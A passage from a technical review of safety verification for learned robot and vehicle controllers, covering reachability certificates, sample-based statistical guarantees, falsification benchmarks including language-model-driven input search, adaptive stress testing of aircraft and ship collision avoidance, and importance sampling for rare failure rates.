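The formula for the stopping robot was easy to guess, but Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a certificate without a guess, by treating safety as an optimisation problem. Let m(s) be the margin in a single state, such as the distance to the wall, with negative values for failure. The value function V(s) is the lowest margin over the rest of the run if the robot uses the best possible control. Some sequence of commands keeps the robot safe exactly when V(s) is at least zero, so the states with V(s) ≥ 0 make up the largest safe set that any controller could achieve. If there are disturbances, the calculation becomes a game against an opponent who picks the worst ones.

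For the stopping robot, the best control is full braking and the worst margin is the distance left when it stops, so V is the same function as B.

In general a computer finds V on a grid of states. It sets V equal to m at every grid point and then repeatedly applies the rule

V(s) = min{ m(s), max over commands u of V(next state) }.

Each round extends the lookahead by one time step. For a robot 1 metre from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, the value starts at 1, then falls to 0.25 with a lookahead of half a second and to 0 with a lookahead of one second. It doesn't change after that, because the robot has stopped.

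The size of the grid limits the method. The race car has five state variables: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. Wang and colleagues used a grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, or about 159 million. Halving the spacing in every direction would multiply the number of points by 32 and require shorter time steps to keep the calculation stable. They put the practical limit at about six state variables on standard hardware, unless the system has special structure.

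The tools in the previous section could handle 12 variables because they follow one set of starting states under one controller for a limited time, rather than covering the whole state space. For representations such as zonotopes, the amount of computation grows only polynomially with the number of variables. The Hamilton-Jacobi calculation instead determines which states at least one controller could keep safe.

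A positive V(s) shows that the robot can be driven safely starting from s, but not that its learned policy will do so. To evaluate an existing policy, one can replace the best command in the rule with the command the policy gives. The result is the worst margin the policy reaches from s, which is the safety margin f from the first section as a function of the starting state.

### Learning a certificate and then proving it

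A neural network can replace the grid. DeepReach, a method by Bansal and Tomlin, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at randomly chosen states. The memory required depends on how complicated the value function is, rather than on the number of grid points. For the race car, Wang and colleagues used 20,000 such states in each training step.

But the trained network satisfies the equation only approximately. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, point out that the error can be positive or negative. The network can therefore give a positive value to a state from which a crash is unavoidable, and the mistake can't be detected from its output. Tabbara (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, notes that the learned value in a state may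 also differ from the margin the robot achieves when it follows the learned policy from there.

Alternating between training and proof is one way to remove the doubt, and some methods do this for controllers. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the version for certificates, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Training a network on sampled states produces a candidate certificate. A solver then uses the full equations of motion either to prove that the conditions hold for every state or to find a state that violates them, which is used in the next round of training.

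For the stopping robot, suppose the learner can only propose functions of the form B = d − kv, for speeds up to 2 m/s. Under full braking, dB/dt = −v + 2k. The learner starts with samples at 0.5 and 1 m/s, and k = 0.5 satisfies the condition at both. The solver then returns the state v = 2, d = 1, where B is zero and falling at 1 m/s. With this state in the data, the learner has to raise k to at least 1. At k = 1, dB/dt = 2 − v, which is never negative in the allowed range, so the solver finds no more counterexamples.

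The state that the solver returned isn't dangerous, because a robot travelling at 2 m/s, 1 metre from the wall, can brake and stop just as it reaches the wall. The solver showed only that the proposed function isn't a valid certificate, which is much weaker evidence that the robot is unsafe than a recorded crash. The final certificate is also cautious. It requires 2 metres at 2 m/s, although 1 metre is enough, because no function of the form d − kv can match the true braking-distance curve.

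The solver's task is hard because it has to cover every state, and much recent work tries to reduce the computation this takes. An older approach restricts B to polynomials and finds the coefficients by convex optimisation. According to Wang and colleagues, this approach scales poorly with the number of state variables and the degree of the polynomial. *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* adds that the results can be numerically sensitive and even unsound. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies the linear bounds from the previous section to a learned certificate. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) handles ReLU networks and claims better performance than existing approaches, particularly on high-dimensional systems.

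*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) removes the need for a separate solver. Its training procedure works on whole sets of states, like the one behind the robust navigation controller, and measures by how much the certificate conditions could be violated anywhere in those sets. If this measure reaches zero, the certificate is valid by construction. The computation required grows polynomially, and the paper reports better results than earlier methods on most of its benchmarks. But training may never bring the measure to zero, in which case it produces no valid certificate.

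### Certificates checked only on samples

When a proof is out of reach, researchers test the learned function on random states and derive a statistical bound. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, give the guarantee in its exact form. Take the set S of states where the learned value is above some threshold. Draw N states independently from S, simulate the learned policy from each one, and count the number of failures, k. Then choose ε and β so that

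Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. With confidence at least 1 − β, the fraction of S from which the policy fails is at most ε. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true fraction were ε. With k = 0 it reduces to (1 − ε)^N, which is the calculation behind the rule of three.

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that ε bounds the probability of a violation, while β bounds the probability that an unlucky sample has made the first bound wrong.

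Lin and Bansal applied the method to three simulated cars that have to avoid one another. The system has nine state variables, too many for a grid. They sampled 3,684,118 states and found 731 failures, so at least 99.979% of states are safe, with 90% confidence. With this many samples, raising the confidence by lowering β from 0.1 to 10⁻¹⁶ increases ε by only about a quarter, according to the formula above.

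An earlier version of their method raised the threshold on the learned value until S contained no sampled failures, so one badly misjudged state could exclude a large region. Allowing some sampled failures in S lowered the guarantee from 99.999% to 99.974% but made the set about 45% larger. The method still depends on the quality of the network. In a simulated rocket landing with no-go zones, no set met a target of 99.99% until Lin and Bansal retrained the network on simulated outcomes.

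Scenario optimisation replaces a requirement on all states with the same requirement on N sampled states, then bounds the probability that a new state would violate it. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) uses the sufficient sample size N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + q), where ε is the bound on that probability, 1 − β is the confidence that the bound holds, and q is the number of quantities the optimiser adjusts. With q = 1, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, 1,582 samples are enough. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula, and *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) likewise presents sampling as the option for high-dimensional systems.

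Conformal prediction ranks errors. Suppose an evaluator measures how much the learned value exceeds the true margin in 999 random states, and the 990th-smallest excess is 0.1 metres. In a new state drawn the same way, there is then at least a 99% chance that the excess is no more than 0.1 metres. The evaluator can subtract 0.1 metres from the learned value everywhere to account for this. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) uses this kind of correction. Lin and Bansal proved that the common "split" form of conformal prediction reduces to scenario optimisation, so both methods give the same bound here.

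### What the violating fraction leaves out

The bound applies to the distribution the evaluator sampled, which is often uniform over a region of states, but a robot doesn't visit states uniformly. Suppose a learned certificate for the stopping robot is wrong only in a band 1 centimetre wide, just inside the true boundary of the unsafe states. If the evaluator samples distances up to 10 metres and speeds up to 2 m/s, the band contains about 0.1% of the states. But a robot that drives at full speed until the learned certificate reaches zero enters the band on every run, brakes 1 centimetre too late, and hits the wall at about 0.2 m/s.

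If an evaluator checks the barrier conditions only in individual states, a small fraction of violations doesn't directly imply a small probability of failure, because each trajectory passes through many states. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) avoids this problem by learning from whole trajectories and bounding the probability that the certificate is invalid for a new one. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) extends this to systems that move continuously between the recorded samples.

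The evaluator also has to test the certificate on samples that were not used to choose it. Suppose someone tests 20 candidate sets, each with a violating fraction just above the limit, using fresh samples for each at 95% confidence. The chance that at least one passes by luck is about 64%. Dividing β by 20 corrects for this, but roughly doubles the number of samples needed in a test that allows no failures. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, obtain a guarantee that holds for all the candidates at once, so they can pick the largest set that passes. Smith and colleagues use a new batch of samples for the final check of each region and leave a guarantee for the complete procedure to future work.

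### A quadrotor checked in simulation and then flown

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, tested this kind of guarantee on two physical robots, a cart-pole with four state variables and a quadrotor with 12. They started from an ellipsoid of states that a classical certificate had proved safe for a linear model of the robot, rather than learning a certificate function. They then trained a neural policy and enlarged the ellipsoid step by step. At each step they simulated runs with random starting states and disturbances. If any run broke a limit on position, angle or speed, or performed too poorly, they added it to the training data and trained again.

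With the violation bound and the allowed chance of error both set at 1%, 459 independent runs without a violation are enough to verify a fixed policy. The final regions had 6.14 times the volume of the original ellipsoid for the cart-pole and 224 times for the quadrotor. The ellipsoid's axes grew by about 57% on average in both cases, but the same growth in length increases volume more for the quadrotor because its region has more dimensions. Policies trained with four versions of standard reinforcement learning all failed the check, with violation rates between 5% and 48% on the original quadrotor region.

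The quadrotor then flew between waypoints in an indoor cage, with and without a large fan blowing at it. The linear controller was the only one with a mathematical proof, but the proof assumed a linear model without disturbances, and the controller failed in the wind. Both neural policies completed the course, and the one that had trained with noise in its sensors and commands followed the path most closely.

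The flights show that the policies can work on a real quadrotor, but they don't confirm the 1% bound. Confirming it at the same confidence would take 459 flights without a failure. The stated confidence also applies only to a single check of one policy. The procedure repeats the check after every round of retraining, and each repetition gives a bad policy another chance to pass. Two quadrotor policies from the first stage of training had passed the check on the original ellipsoid but failed to complete the course in a more detailed simulator.

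### Verification or estimation

Researchers disagree about what to call these results. Curcio and colleagues describe their policies as formally verified, and Lin and Bansal also use the word verification. One argument for this usage is that the evaluator states the region and the specification in advance, and a theorem connects the samples to the conclusion. Lin and Bansal argue that the remaining doubt is negligible in practice when β is 10⁻¹⁶. Computer proofs are also open to doubt, as the numerical problems with polynomial certificates show.

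Others reserve the word "verification" for proofs. *Training with Hard Constraints* calls its sample-based guarantee weaker than its proof-based one, because violating states may still exist. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checks sampled runs of household robots controlled by large AI models against temporal logic rules. It states that this gives no formal safety guarantee and is closer to statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from simulated runs.

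The stricter usage fits the three questions better. A very small β makes the bound on ε more certain but does not make ε zero. The set that Lin and Bansal certified for the three cars contains 731 known counterexamples, so the policy is not safe from every state in the set. Their result is an upper bound on a probability, which belongs to estimation. It is not yet a bound on the failure probability p, because the samples came from S and not from the operating distribution P₀.

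## Falsification: searching for a failure

Lin and Bansal found the 731 failures in their three-car test by sampling 3.7 million starting states at random. Falsification searches for failures deliberately. A program picks a disturbance, simulates the closed loop and uses the outcome to pick the next disturbance, until a run violates the specification or the budget is used up.

### The case for a single failing run

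Most falsification tools are black-box methods and need only a simulator that accepts disturbances and a specification that a computer can check. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, ACAS X, which they had obtained from the US Federal Aviation Administration as compiled software. They could run the program but not read its internal state, so a reachability tool could not have analyzed it.

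A counterexample is also easy to check, because anyone with the same simulator can run it again. The ARCH competition, introduced in the section on reachability, has a falsification category in which the organisers check the inputs that teams submit. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes violations that failed this check. They came from FalCAuN, a tool that samples signals at intervals and ignores what happens in between. A violation that passes the check is a real failure in the simulator, but whether the real robot would fail in the same way depends on how accurate the simulator is.

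A failing run can also help engineers find what to repair. In several of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found, the two aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an instruction, and the pilot then started to climb from below the other aircraft. A failure rate alone would not have revealed the role of the pilot's reaction time. The researchers reported their results to the ACAS X developers. Failing runs can also serve as training data, as they did for the quadrotor in the previous section.

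### How a requirement becomes a number

Most search methods need to know how close a safe run came to failing. Signal temporal logic, the formal language mentioned in the first section, provides this along with the verdict. Take the requirement "the speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds". If v(t) is the speed at time t, the safety margin is

f = min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 20 of (120 − v(t)),

which is the gap between the limit and the highest speed in the first 20 seconds.

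This requirement is called AT1 in the ARCH competition. It applies to a simulated car with an automatic transmission, and the disturbance is the driver's use of the throttle and brake. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through two runs. In the first, the driver holds full throttle for about 17 seconds and then eases off. The speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so the margin is 0.4. It passes 120 shortly afterwards, but the requirement no longer applies by then. In the second run, the driver never eases off, the speed reaches 120.2, and the margin is −0.2.

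A few rules extend the margin to longer requirements:

- For "A and B", take the smaller of the two margins.
- For "A or B", take the larger.
- For "not A", reverse the sign.
- For "always A", take the minimum over time.
- For "eventually A", take the maximum over time.

"And" becomes a minimum because both parts must hold, so the part closer to failing sets the margin. The rules can also be nested. In one ARCH benchmark, five cars drive in a line. One requirement is that for every moment in the first 70 seconds, the gap between the last two cars must reach 15 within the following 30 seconds. To compute the margin, a tool finds the largest gap in the 30 seconds after each moment, subtracts 15, and then takes the smallest of these values.

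However, combining several safety margins into one number can hide how close a system is to violating one of its requirements. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, mention a self-driving controller that must keep the car's heading within 90 degrees and its distance from the centre line below 2 metres. Suppose the heading reaches 60 degrees and the distance 1.5 metres. The margins are 30 and 0.5, and the combined margin is the smaller of the two, 0.5. If the heading then rises to 85 degrees, the car is much closer to violating the heading limit, but the combined margin is still 0.5. A search that relies on this number cannot detect the effect of the heading until it is within half a degree of its limit.

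Researchers call this the scale problem, and it also affects requirements of the form "if A then B". AT6b, for example, requires that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 30 seconds, the road speed stays below 50 for the first eight seconds. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the margin is the larger of the peak engine speed minus 3,000 and 50 minus the peak road speed. When the engine peaks at 3,500 rpm, the first number is 500, while the second can never exceed 50. The road speed therefore has no effect on the margin until the engine's peak is within 50 rpm of its limit.

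Dividing each signal by its usual range can reduce the problem. ForeSee, one of the tools in the competition, avoids comparing the numbers. It uses the margin for selected parts of the requirement and checks only whether the other parts are true or false. It searches over which parts to select as well as over the inputs.

Gears cause a different problem because they take only whole-number values. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report that the margin of the gear requirements stays at fixed levels, such as 0.5, so small changes to the input often give a search no direction to follow.

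### How a search chooses the next run

A search requires the disturbance to be described by a finite list of numbers. For AT1, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use seven throttle values and three brake values, evenly spaced over 50 seconds and joined by smooth curves, so the search space has ten dimensions.

The simplest method is uniform random sampling, which ignores the margin and serves as a baseline. Simulated annealing is a common method that does use it. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the procedure runs as follows:

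1. Draw a random input, run the system and compute the margin.
2. Change the input slightly and run the system again.
3. If the new margin is negative, stop and return the input.
4. If the new margin is lower than the old one, keep the new input. If it is higher by Δ, keep it with probability e^(−Δ/T).
5. Reduce T and return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, start again from a new random input.

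T is called the temperature. At T = 1, the search accepts a change that raises the margin by 0.5 about 61% of the time, and at T = 0.1 less than 1% of the time. Early on, when T is high, the search can leave a region where every small change makes the margin worse. Later, when T is low, it mostly improves its current input.

Evolutionary methods work with a group of inputs at a time. ForeSee uses CMA-ES, which draws a cloud of inputs, keeps those with the lowest margins, and then moves and stretches the cloud toward them. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the runs so far and uses it to choose a next input whose predicted margin is low or very uncertain. This takes more computation per step, which is worthwhile when each simulation is slow.

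Surrogate methods replace the slow system with a fast approximation. ARIsTEO learns an approximate model from recorded inputs and outputs, searches for a failure in that model, and then tries the input that caused it on the original simulator. If the original doesn't fail, ARIsTEO uses the result to improve the approximation. FReaK learns a linear model and computes its reachable sets to find the run with the lowest margin. Computing reachable sets is a verification technique, but it gives no guarantee here because the linear model may be wrong. A failure found in the linear model therefore counts only if it also occurs in the simulator.

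Shi and colleagues replaced only the controller. Their tool, Synthify, imitates a neural-network controller with a small program of one or a few linear controllers, because they report that neural networks can take 4 to 50 times as long to run as linear controllers. On eight control systems, Synthify found a first violation 12.8 times faster than Ψ-TaLiRo, an established falsification toolbox. When a specification has several parts, a search tends to report the same easy violation repeatedly. Synthify therefore concentrates on one part at a time, usually the most promising and sometimes a random one, and its violations covered more than twice as many parts as Ψ-TaLiRo's.

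Reinforcement learning builds the disturbance step by step while the system runs. CRLFal, new to the competition in 2026, trains a network to choose each input based on the system's current state. It rewards the network at every step according to how much the system's latest behaviour contributes to a violation, rather than waiting for the final margin.

Two tools from 2026 ask a large language model to propose the inputs. LLM-Falsifier, by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, gives a model the requirement, the names of the inputs and the results of up to ten earlier runs. For AT1, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini proposed an input that broke the speed limit on the first simulation in all ten trials. A numerical optimiser could hardly do this, because at the start it has no information about what the ten numbers do. The names appear to make the difference. When the prompt listed the inputs only by number,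 the smaller gpt-5-nano needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed in one trial of ten. With the names and the requirement in the prompt, it needed 1.4 and never failed. (The benchmark has been public for about a decade, so the training data may include discussions of it, but full throttle is an obvious thing to try.)

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared LLM-Falsifier with the tools from the 2025 competition, and it ranked first or joint first on 14 of 21 requirements. They stopped each trial after 100 simulations to save money, and LLM-Falsifier found no violations on four requirements. The approach also seems weak where names carry little information. In one benchmark, a neural network controls the position of a levitating magnet, and the only input is the target position. Random sampling found a violation in all ten trials, after 38.6 simulations on average, while the language model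 succeeded in one.

### The 2026 falsification results

Khandait and colleagues asked the teams to run ten trials per requirement, each with at most 1,500 simulations. The table shows how many trials succeeded for four requirements, with the mean number of simulations in those trials in brackets. ConBO-LS is the Bayesian method in Ψ-TaLiRo, and ATheNA uses simulated annealing.

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | ConBO-LS | ForeSee | CRLFal |
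|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (speed) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 (472.6) | 10 (30.7) |
| AT2 (engine speed) | 10 (7.6) | 10 (17.2) | 10 (179.2) | 10 (9.7) | 7 (52.4) | 10 (20.7) |
| AT51 (first gear) | 1 (923.0) | 0 | 5 (390.2) | 0 | 10 (34.0) | 10 (40.7) |
| CC4 (gap between cars) | 0 | 0 | 2 (618.0) | 0 | 8 (522.8) | 8 (43.6) |

AT1 is hard because only a tiny part of the input space violates it. In the example from Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, even full throttle throughout exceeded the limit by just 0.2. In 15,000 runs, random sampling found no failure, so by the rule of three, fewer than one input in 5,000 is a counterexample. ATheNA found none either, although its developers had given it a scoring function for AT1 that rewards high throttle and low braking. FalCAuN found violations in all ten trials, after 448 simulations. It probably helped that FalCAuN considers only three throttle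 settings (0, 50 and 100), one of which is the maximum.

AT2 requires the engine to stay below 4,750 rpm for ten seconds. Random sampling needed 7.6 simulations on average to find a violation, fewer than any of the optimisers. When violations are this common, an optimiser offers little advantage.

The competition has two input formats. The table uses results from the freer format, in which teams can choose any signal made of continuous pieces. In the constrained format, the inputs for the car with the automatic transmission are constant between jumps, which can occur at most every five seconds. CRLFal supports only the constrained format, so its entries come from the table for that format. ForeSee also used piecewise constant signals, and its figures are the same in both tables. Both tools' counterexamples are valid in the freer format too, but the tools in the table did not all search the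 same space of inputs.

The input format explains most of the difference for AT51, which requires the car to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. With constrained inputs, random sampling found a failure in all ten trials, after 20.5 simulations on average, faster than both ForeSee and CRLFal. This format probably helps because sudden jumps in the throttle make the car change gear quickly. For AT1 and CC4, random sampling found no failures in either format, so the advantage of ForeSee and CRLFal looks real. CRLFal also stopped each trial after only 100 simulations.

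The constrained results suggest that the scale problem matters in practice. On AT6b, which combines engine speed and road speed, random sampling found a violation in all ten trials, with a mean of about 470 simulations. ForeSee also found one in all ten, with a mean of only 252, while ARIsTEO found one in four trials. ARIsTEO may have done worse than random sampling because a misleading margin guided its search, though its approximate model could also be the cause.

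GLLMPro, the second tool based on a language model, used only constrained inputs. It found a violation of AT1 on the first simulation in every trial, but on AT51 it needed 36.4 simulations on average and was slower than random sampling. Khandait and colleagues did not name a winner, because no tool was better than all the others across the benchmarks.

### When a search finds nothing

Random sampling, ARIsTEO, ATheNA and ConBO-LS found no failure in a total of 40 trials on AT1. A tester who used only these methods might have concluded that the car cannot exceed 120 in 20 seconds, but using a language model would have let them find a counterexample in one simulation.

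The steam condenser benchmark, whose controller is a recurrent neural network, shows even more clearly that an unsuccessful search is evidence about the search method as much as about the system. No tool in the 2026 results found a violation. FReaK did not take part that year, but in 2025 it found one on the same benchmark in all ten of its trials, after 45.1 simulations on average, according to the comparison by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues.

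This makes it risky to treat a fixed amount of searching as a safety test. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) write in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* that a system counts as safe if a finite exploration finds no failure, or if its estimated failure probability is low enough. By the first criterion, the steam condenser would have failed in 2025 and passed in 2026.

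A better argument for relying on an unsuccessful search is that some methods also estimate how much they could have missed. Part-X, another method in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, is the only one in the 2026 report that does this. It starts with 20 simulations spread over the input space and fits their margins with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the margin for any untried input and gives a range of uncertainty. Part-X classifies a region as satisfying the requirement if the predicted margin there is positive with high confidence, and as violating it if the margin is negative with high confidence. It splits each remaining region in two, runs more simulations in each part and fits a new model there. After at most 2,000 simulations, it uses the fitted models to estimate what fraction of the input space violates the requirement, with lower and upper bounds at 95% confidence.

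Part-X assumes that the margin is locally continuous, which allows it to jump in places. The bounds also depend on how well the fitted models approximate the margin between the simulated inputs. The fraction is not the failure probability p, because it gives every pattern of throttle and brake equal weight, however unlikely the pattern is.

Part-X's result for AT1 is plausible. It found a violation in all ten trials, after 34.9 simulations on average, and gave bounds of 0 and 0.07% for the violating fraction, which is consistent with the 15,000 random runs without a failure. For CC4, it found no violation and gave zero for both bounds, but ForeSee and CRLFal each found violations in eight of their ten trials, and the organisers confirmed those runs. The violating region could still be too small to show up in a rounded figure.

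Other intervals are harder to defend. The random baseline offers a simple check, because if random sampling needs 74 simulations on average to find a violation, about one input in 74 is a violation. The comparison is fairest with constrained inputs, where the format is fixed:

| Requirement | Part-X bounds | Estimate from random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 0 to 0.06% | below 0.02% |
| AT52 | 0 to 0 | about 1.3% |
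| AT6a | 5.8% to 19.4% | about 0.6% |

On AT52, Part-X gave an upper bound of zero even though it had found violations in all ten trials. AT52 is a gear requirement, and Gaussian processes have difficulty fitting a margin that stays level and then jumps. On AT6a, the lower bound is about nine times the random estimate. With only ten trials, that estimate could be off by a factor of about two, but hardly by nine. Khandait and colleagues chose not to analyse the intervals in depth. For now, an engineer should check such an interval against random samples before relying on it.

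### Adaptive stress testing and the most likely failure

Ordinary falsification accepts any allowed disturbance, including one that will never happen. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the robot's lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that crash, so finding it reveals little about the robot. Their method, adaptive stress testing, searches for the most likely failure instead.

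The method treats the search as a Markov decision process, the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. Here the agent plays against the system under test. The state s is the state of the whole simulation, and the action is the next disturbance x, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's turn. The rewards are

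- log p(x | s) at each step, where p(x | s) is the probability density of that disturbance in that state,
- −d at the end of a run without a failure, where d is how far the run was from failing, and
- a fixed bonus R at the end of a run with a failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total reward is also the most likely. Suppose one failure requires a single event with probability 10⁻⁹, while another requires ten events in a row with a probability of 0.3 each. Their totals are −20.7 and −12.0, so the agent earns a higher reward for finding the second. Engineers can often learn more from a series of fairly common events like this than from a single extremely rare one.

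The bonus R has to be large enough for a failing run to score higher than a more likely safe run. For example, a safe run with a log-probability of −5 that misses a collision by 3 units scores −8, and a failing run with a log-probability of −12 scores R − 12. If R is less than 4, the agent scores higher by choosing likely disturbances and never causing a failure. The distance d matters early in the search, before the agent has found a failure, because subtracting it gives higher scores to safe runs that came closer to a collision.

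ACAS X posed a further problem because its internal state was hidden from the agent. Lee and colleagues solved this by having the agent choose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step, instead of choosing the disturbance directly. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same run, so the agent can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there.

To choose the seeds, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the sequences tried so far. At each branch it picks the seed with the highest value of

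Q + c√(ln N / n),

where Q is the average total reward after choosing that seed, N is the number of visits to the branch, n is the number of times the search has chosen that seed there, and c is a constant. The second term is large for seeds with few tries, which keeps the search from settling too early on the first promising sequence. From time to time the algorithm adds a new random seed to the branch, and when it reaches a point outside the tree, it completes the run with random seeds.

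### Two aircraft on a collision course

Lee and colleagues applied the method to 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, with starting positions drawn from a statistical model of US radar data. A failure was a near mid-air collision, defined by the same 500- and 100-foot limits as in the first section. The pilots followed every instruction after a fixed delay, which was five seconds for the first instruction and three for later changes. The agent controlled how they flew the rest of the time. It found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100 encounters after 2,000 iterations on each.

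The researchers point out that the other 82 results are ambiguous, because a failure may not be reachable from those starting positions or the search may have missed it. The 18% is the search's success rate, not the probability that the system fails. In about six million separate simulated encounters based on the same statistical model, another version of ACAS X had a near-collision about 0.017% of the time, roughly a thousandth of the search's success rate.

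The usefulness of finding the most likely failure depends on how realistic the probability model is. In one group of near-collisions, pilots first manoeuvred against the instruction and obeyed it only after the delay. Lee and colleagues note that pilots do not normally fly this way. The simulation allowed it because the pilots kept following their earlier, randomly generated plans during the delay, regardless of the instruction. In another case, one aircraft turned unusually fast while the other descended steeply. Lee and colleagues judged this combination very rare in practice, yet its probability density was about 12 times that of the altitude-crossing encounter. The two runs also differed in length, 48 and 36 seconds, which makes their densities hard to compare.

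Lee and colleagues also developed a differential version for comparing two systems, such as a new release and the previous one. Both systems run in parallel with the same seeds, and the agent receives a reward when the new system fails and the old one does not. This suits learned components well, since engineers retrain them often and want to know whether retraining has introduced new failures.

### Stress-testing a ship's collision avoidance

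Sitorus and colleagues extended adaptive stress testing to ships in 2026. Their simulator combines models of subsystems, such as propulsion and navigation, that may come from different companies. The companies can supply these models in compiled form to protect their designs, so the agent observes only selected inputs and outputs. Lee and colleagues handled hidden state by replaying seeds, whereas Sitorus and colleagues train a recurrent neural network, which retains information from earlier observations and can use it to compensate for what it can't observe directly.

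The agent tries to make several ships collide with a target ship that has a collision-avoidance system. It steers them by choosing points for them to sail toward. The reward is higher for courses that could intercept the target ship and lower for abrupt changes of direction, because ships that zigzag toward it would make the test unrealistic.

A trained network can be reused across encounters, whereas tree search starts afresh for each one. Sitorus and colleagues trained their network on many traffic situations and report that it carried over to different encounters and improved with further training. They also found that the same agent could be made effective against another version of the collision-avoidance system. Testing each new release would therefore take less effort, but an agent trained against an old version may be slow to find failures that exist only in the new one.

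## Estimation in simulation: measuring rare failures

Some robots will fail occasionally however well engineers build them. A car in city traffic depends on what other drivers do, and a rocket landing in gusty wind will sometimes miss its pad. For such systems, knowing how often they fail, and in what ways, is more useful than knowing that they can fail. If an engineer had to choose between two rocket designs that both sometimes miss, knowing each design's failure probability would help a lot. A falsification tool would find a failing run for each design, and a verification tool could prove neither safe, so these results wouldn't show which one to build.

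Estimation can also show which kinds of failure are common. By contrast, falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024). Sinha and colleagues say that risk also gives engineers, regulators and the public a common language. Estimation requires a simulator and an operating distribution P₀, and can take a very large number of simulations when failures are rare.

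### The cost of plain Monte Carlo

The simplest method, plain Monte Carlo, draws n disturbances from P₀, simulates each one and divides the number of failures by n. A run counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p), and the average over n independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/n. An error of 0.001 is small if p is 0.1 and enormous if p is 0.0001, so the useful measure is the variance divided by p²:

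relative variance = (1 − p)/(pn).

The relative error is the square root of the relative variance. The stopping robot from the first section hits the wall with probability 0.00135. A relative error of 10% means a relative variance of 0.01, which takes about 74,000 runs, of which about 100 end in a collision. For any small p, a 10% error takes enough runs to produce about 100 failures. *A survey of rare event simulation methods for static input–output models* accordingly gives a figure of a million runs or more when p is around 10⁻⁴.

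The formula does not depend on the number of state variables or the size of the neural network. Plain Monte Carlo is also unbiased, easy to run in parallel, and needs no access to the robot's internals. Its only real weakness is that it needs many runs when p is small. One of the simulated racing agents described below fails in about 9.5 runs per million, and a run can take up to a minute to simulate. Measuring its failure rate to within 10% would take about 10.5 million runs, or up to 20 years on one processor.

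### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws disturbances from a different distribution, the proposal, under which failures are common, and then corrects for the change. Let p₀(x) be the density of a disturbance under P₀ and q(x) its density under the proposal. The failure probability is the integral of p₀(x) over all failing disturbances. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives

p = ∫ over failures of [p₀(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx,

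which is an average under the proposal. So each failing run counts as w(x) = p₀(x)/q(x) instead of 1, each safe run counts as 0, and the estimate is the total divided by n. It is unbiased if the proposal can produce every failure that P₀ can produce.

For the stopping robot, the sensor error e has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres under P₀, and the robot collides when e exceeds 0.3 metres. With a proposal that has the same standard deviation but a mean of 0.3 metres, half the runs end in a collision, and the weight is w(e) = exp(4.5 − 30e). A collision at e = 0.3 counts as 0.011 and one at e = 0.4 as 0.00055, because the proposal increases the probability density of larger errors by a greater factor.

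The relative variance is the average of the squared outcomes divided by p², minus 1, all divided by n. Here that is 3.39/n, so a 10% error takes about 340 runs instead of 74,000. The ideal proposal would be P₀ restricted to the failures. Every run would fail with a weight of exactly p, so a single run would give the right answer. But constructing this proposal requires already knowing p, so practical methods try to approximate it.

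A poor approximation can be worse than none. In the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. In the example, the variance is infinite if the proposal stays centred at 0.3 metres but has a standard deviation of 0.07 or less. Very large errors are then so much rarer under the proposal than under P₀ that their weights grow without limit.

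### A missed failure mode

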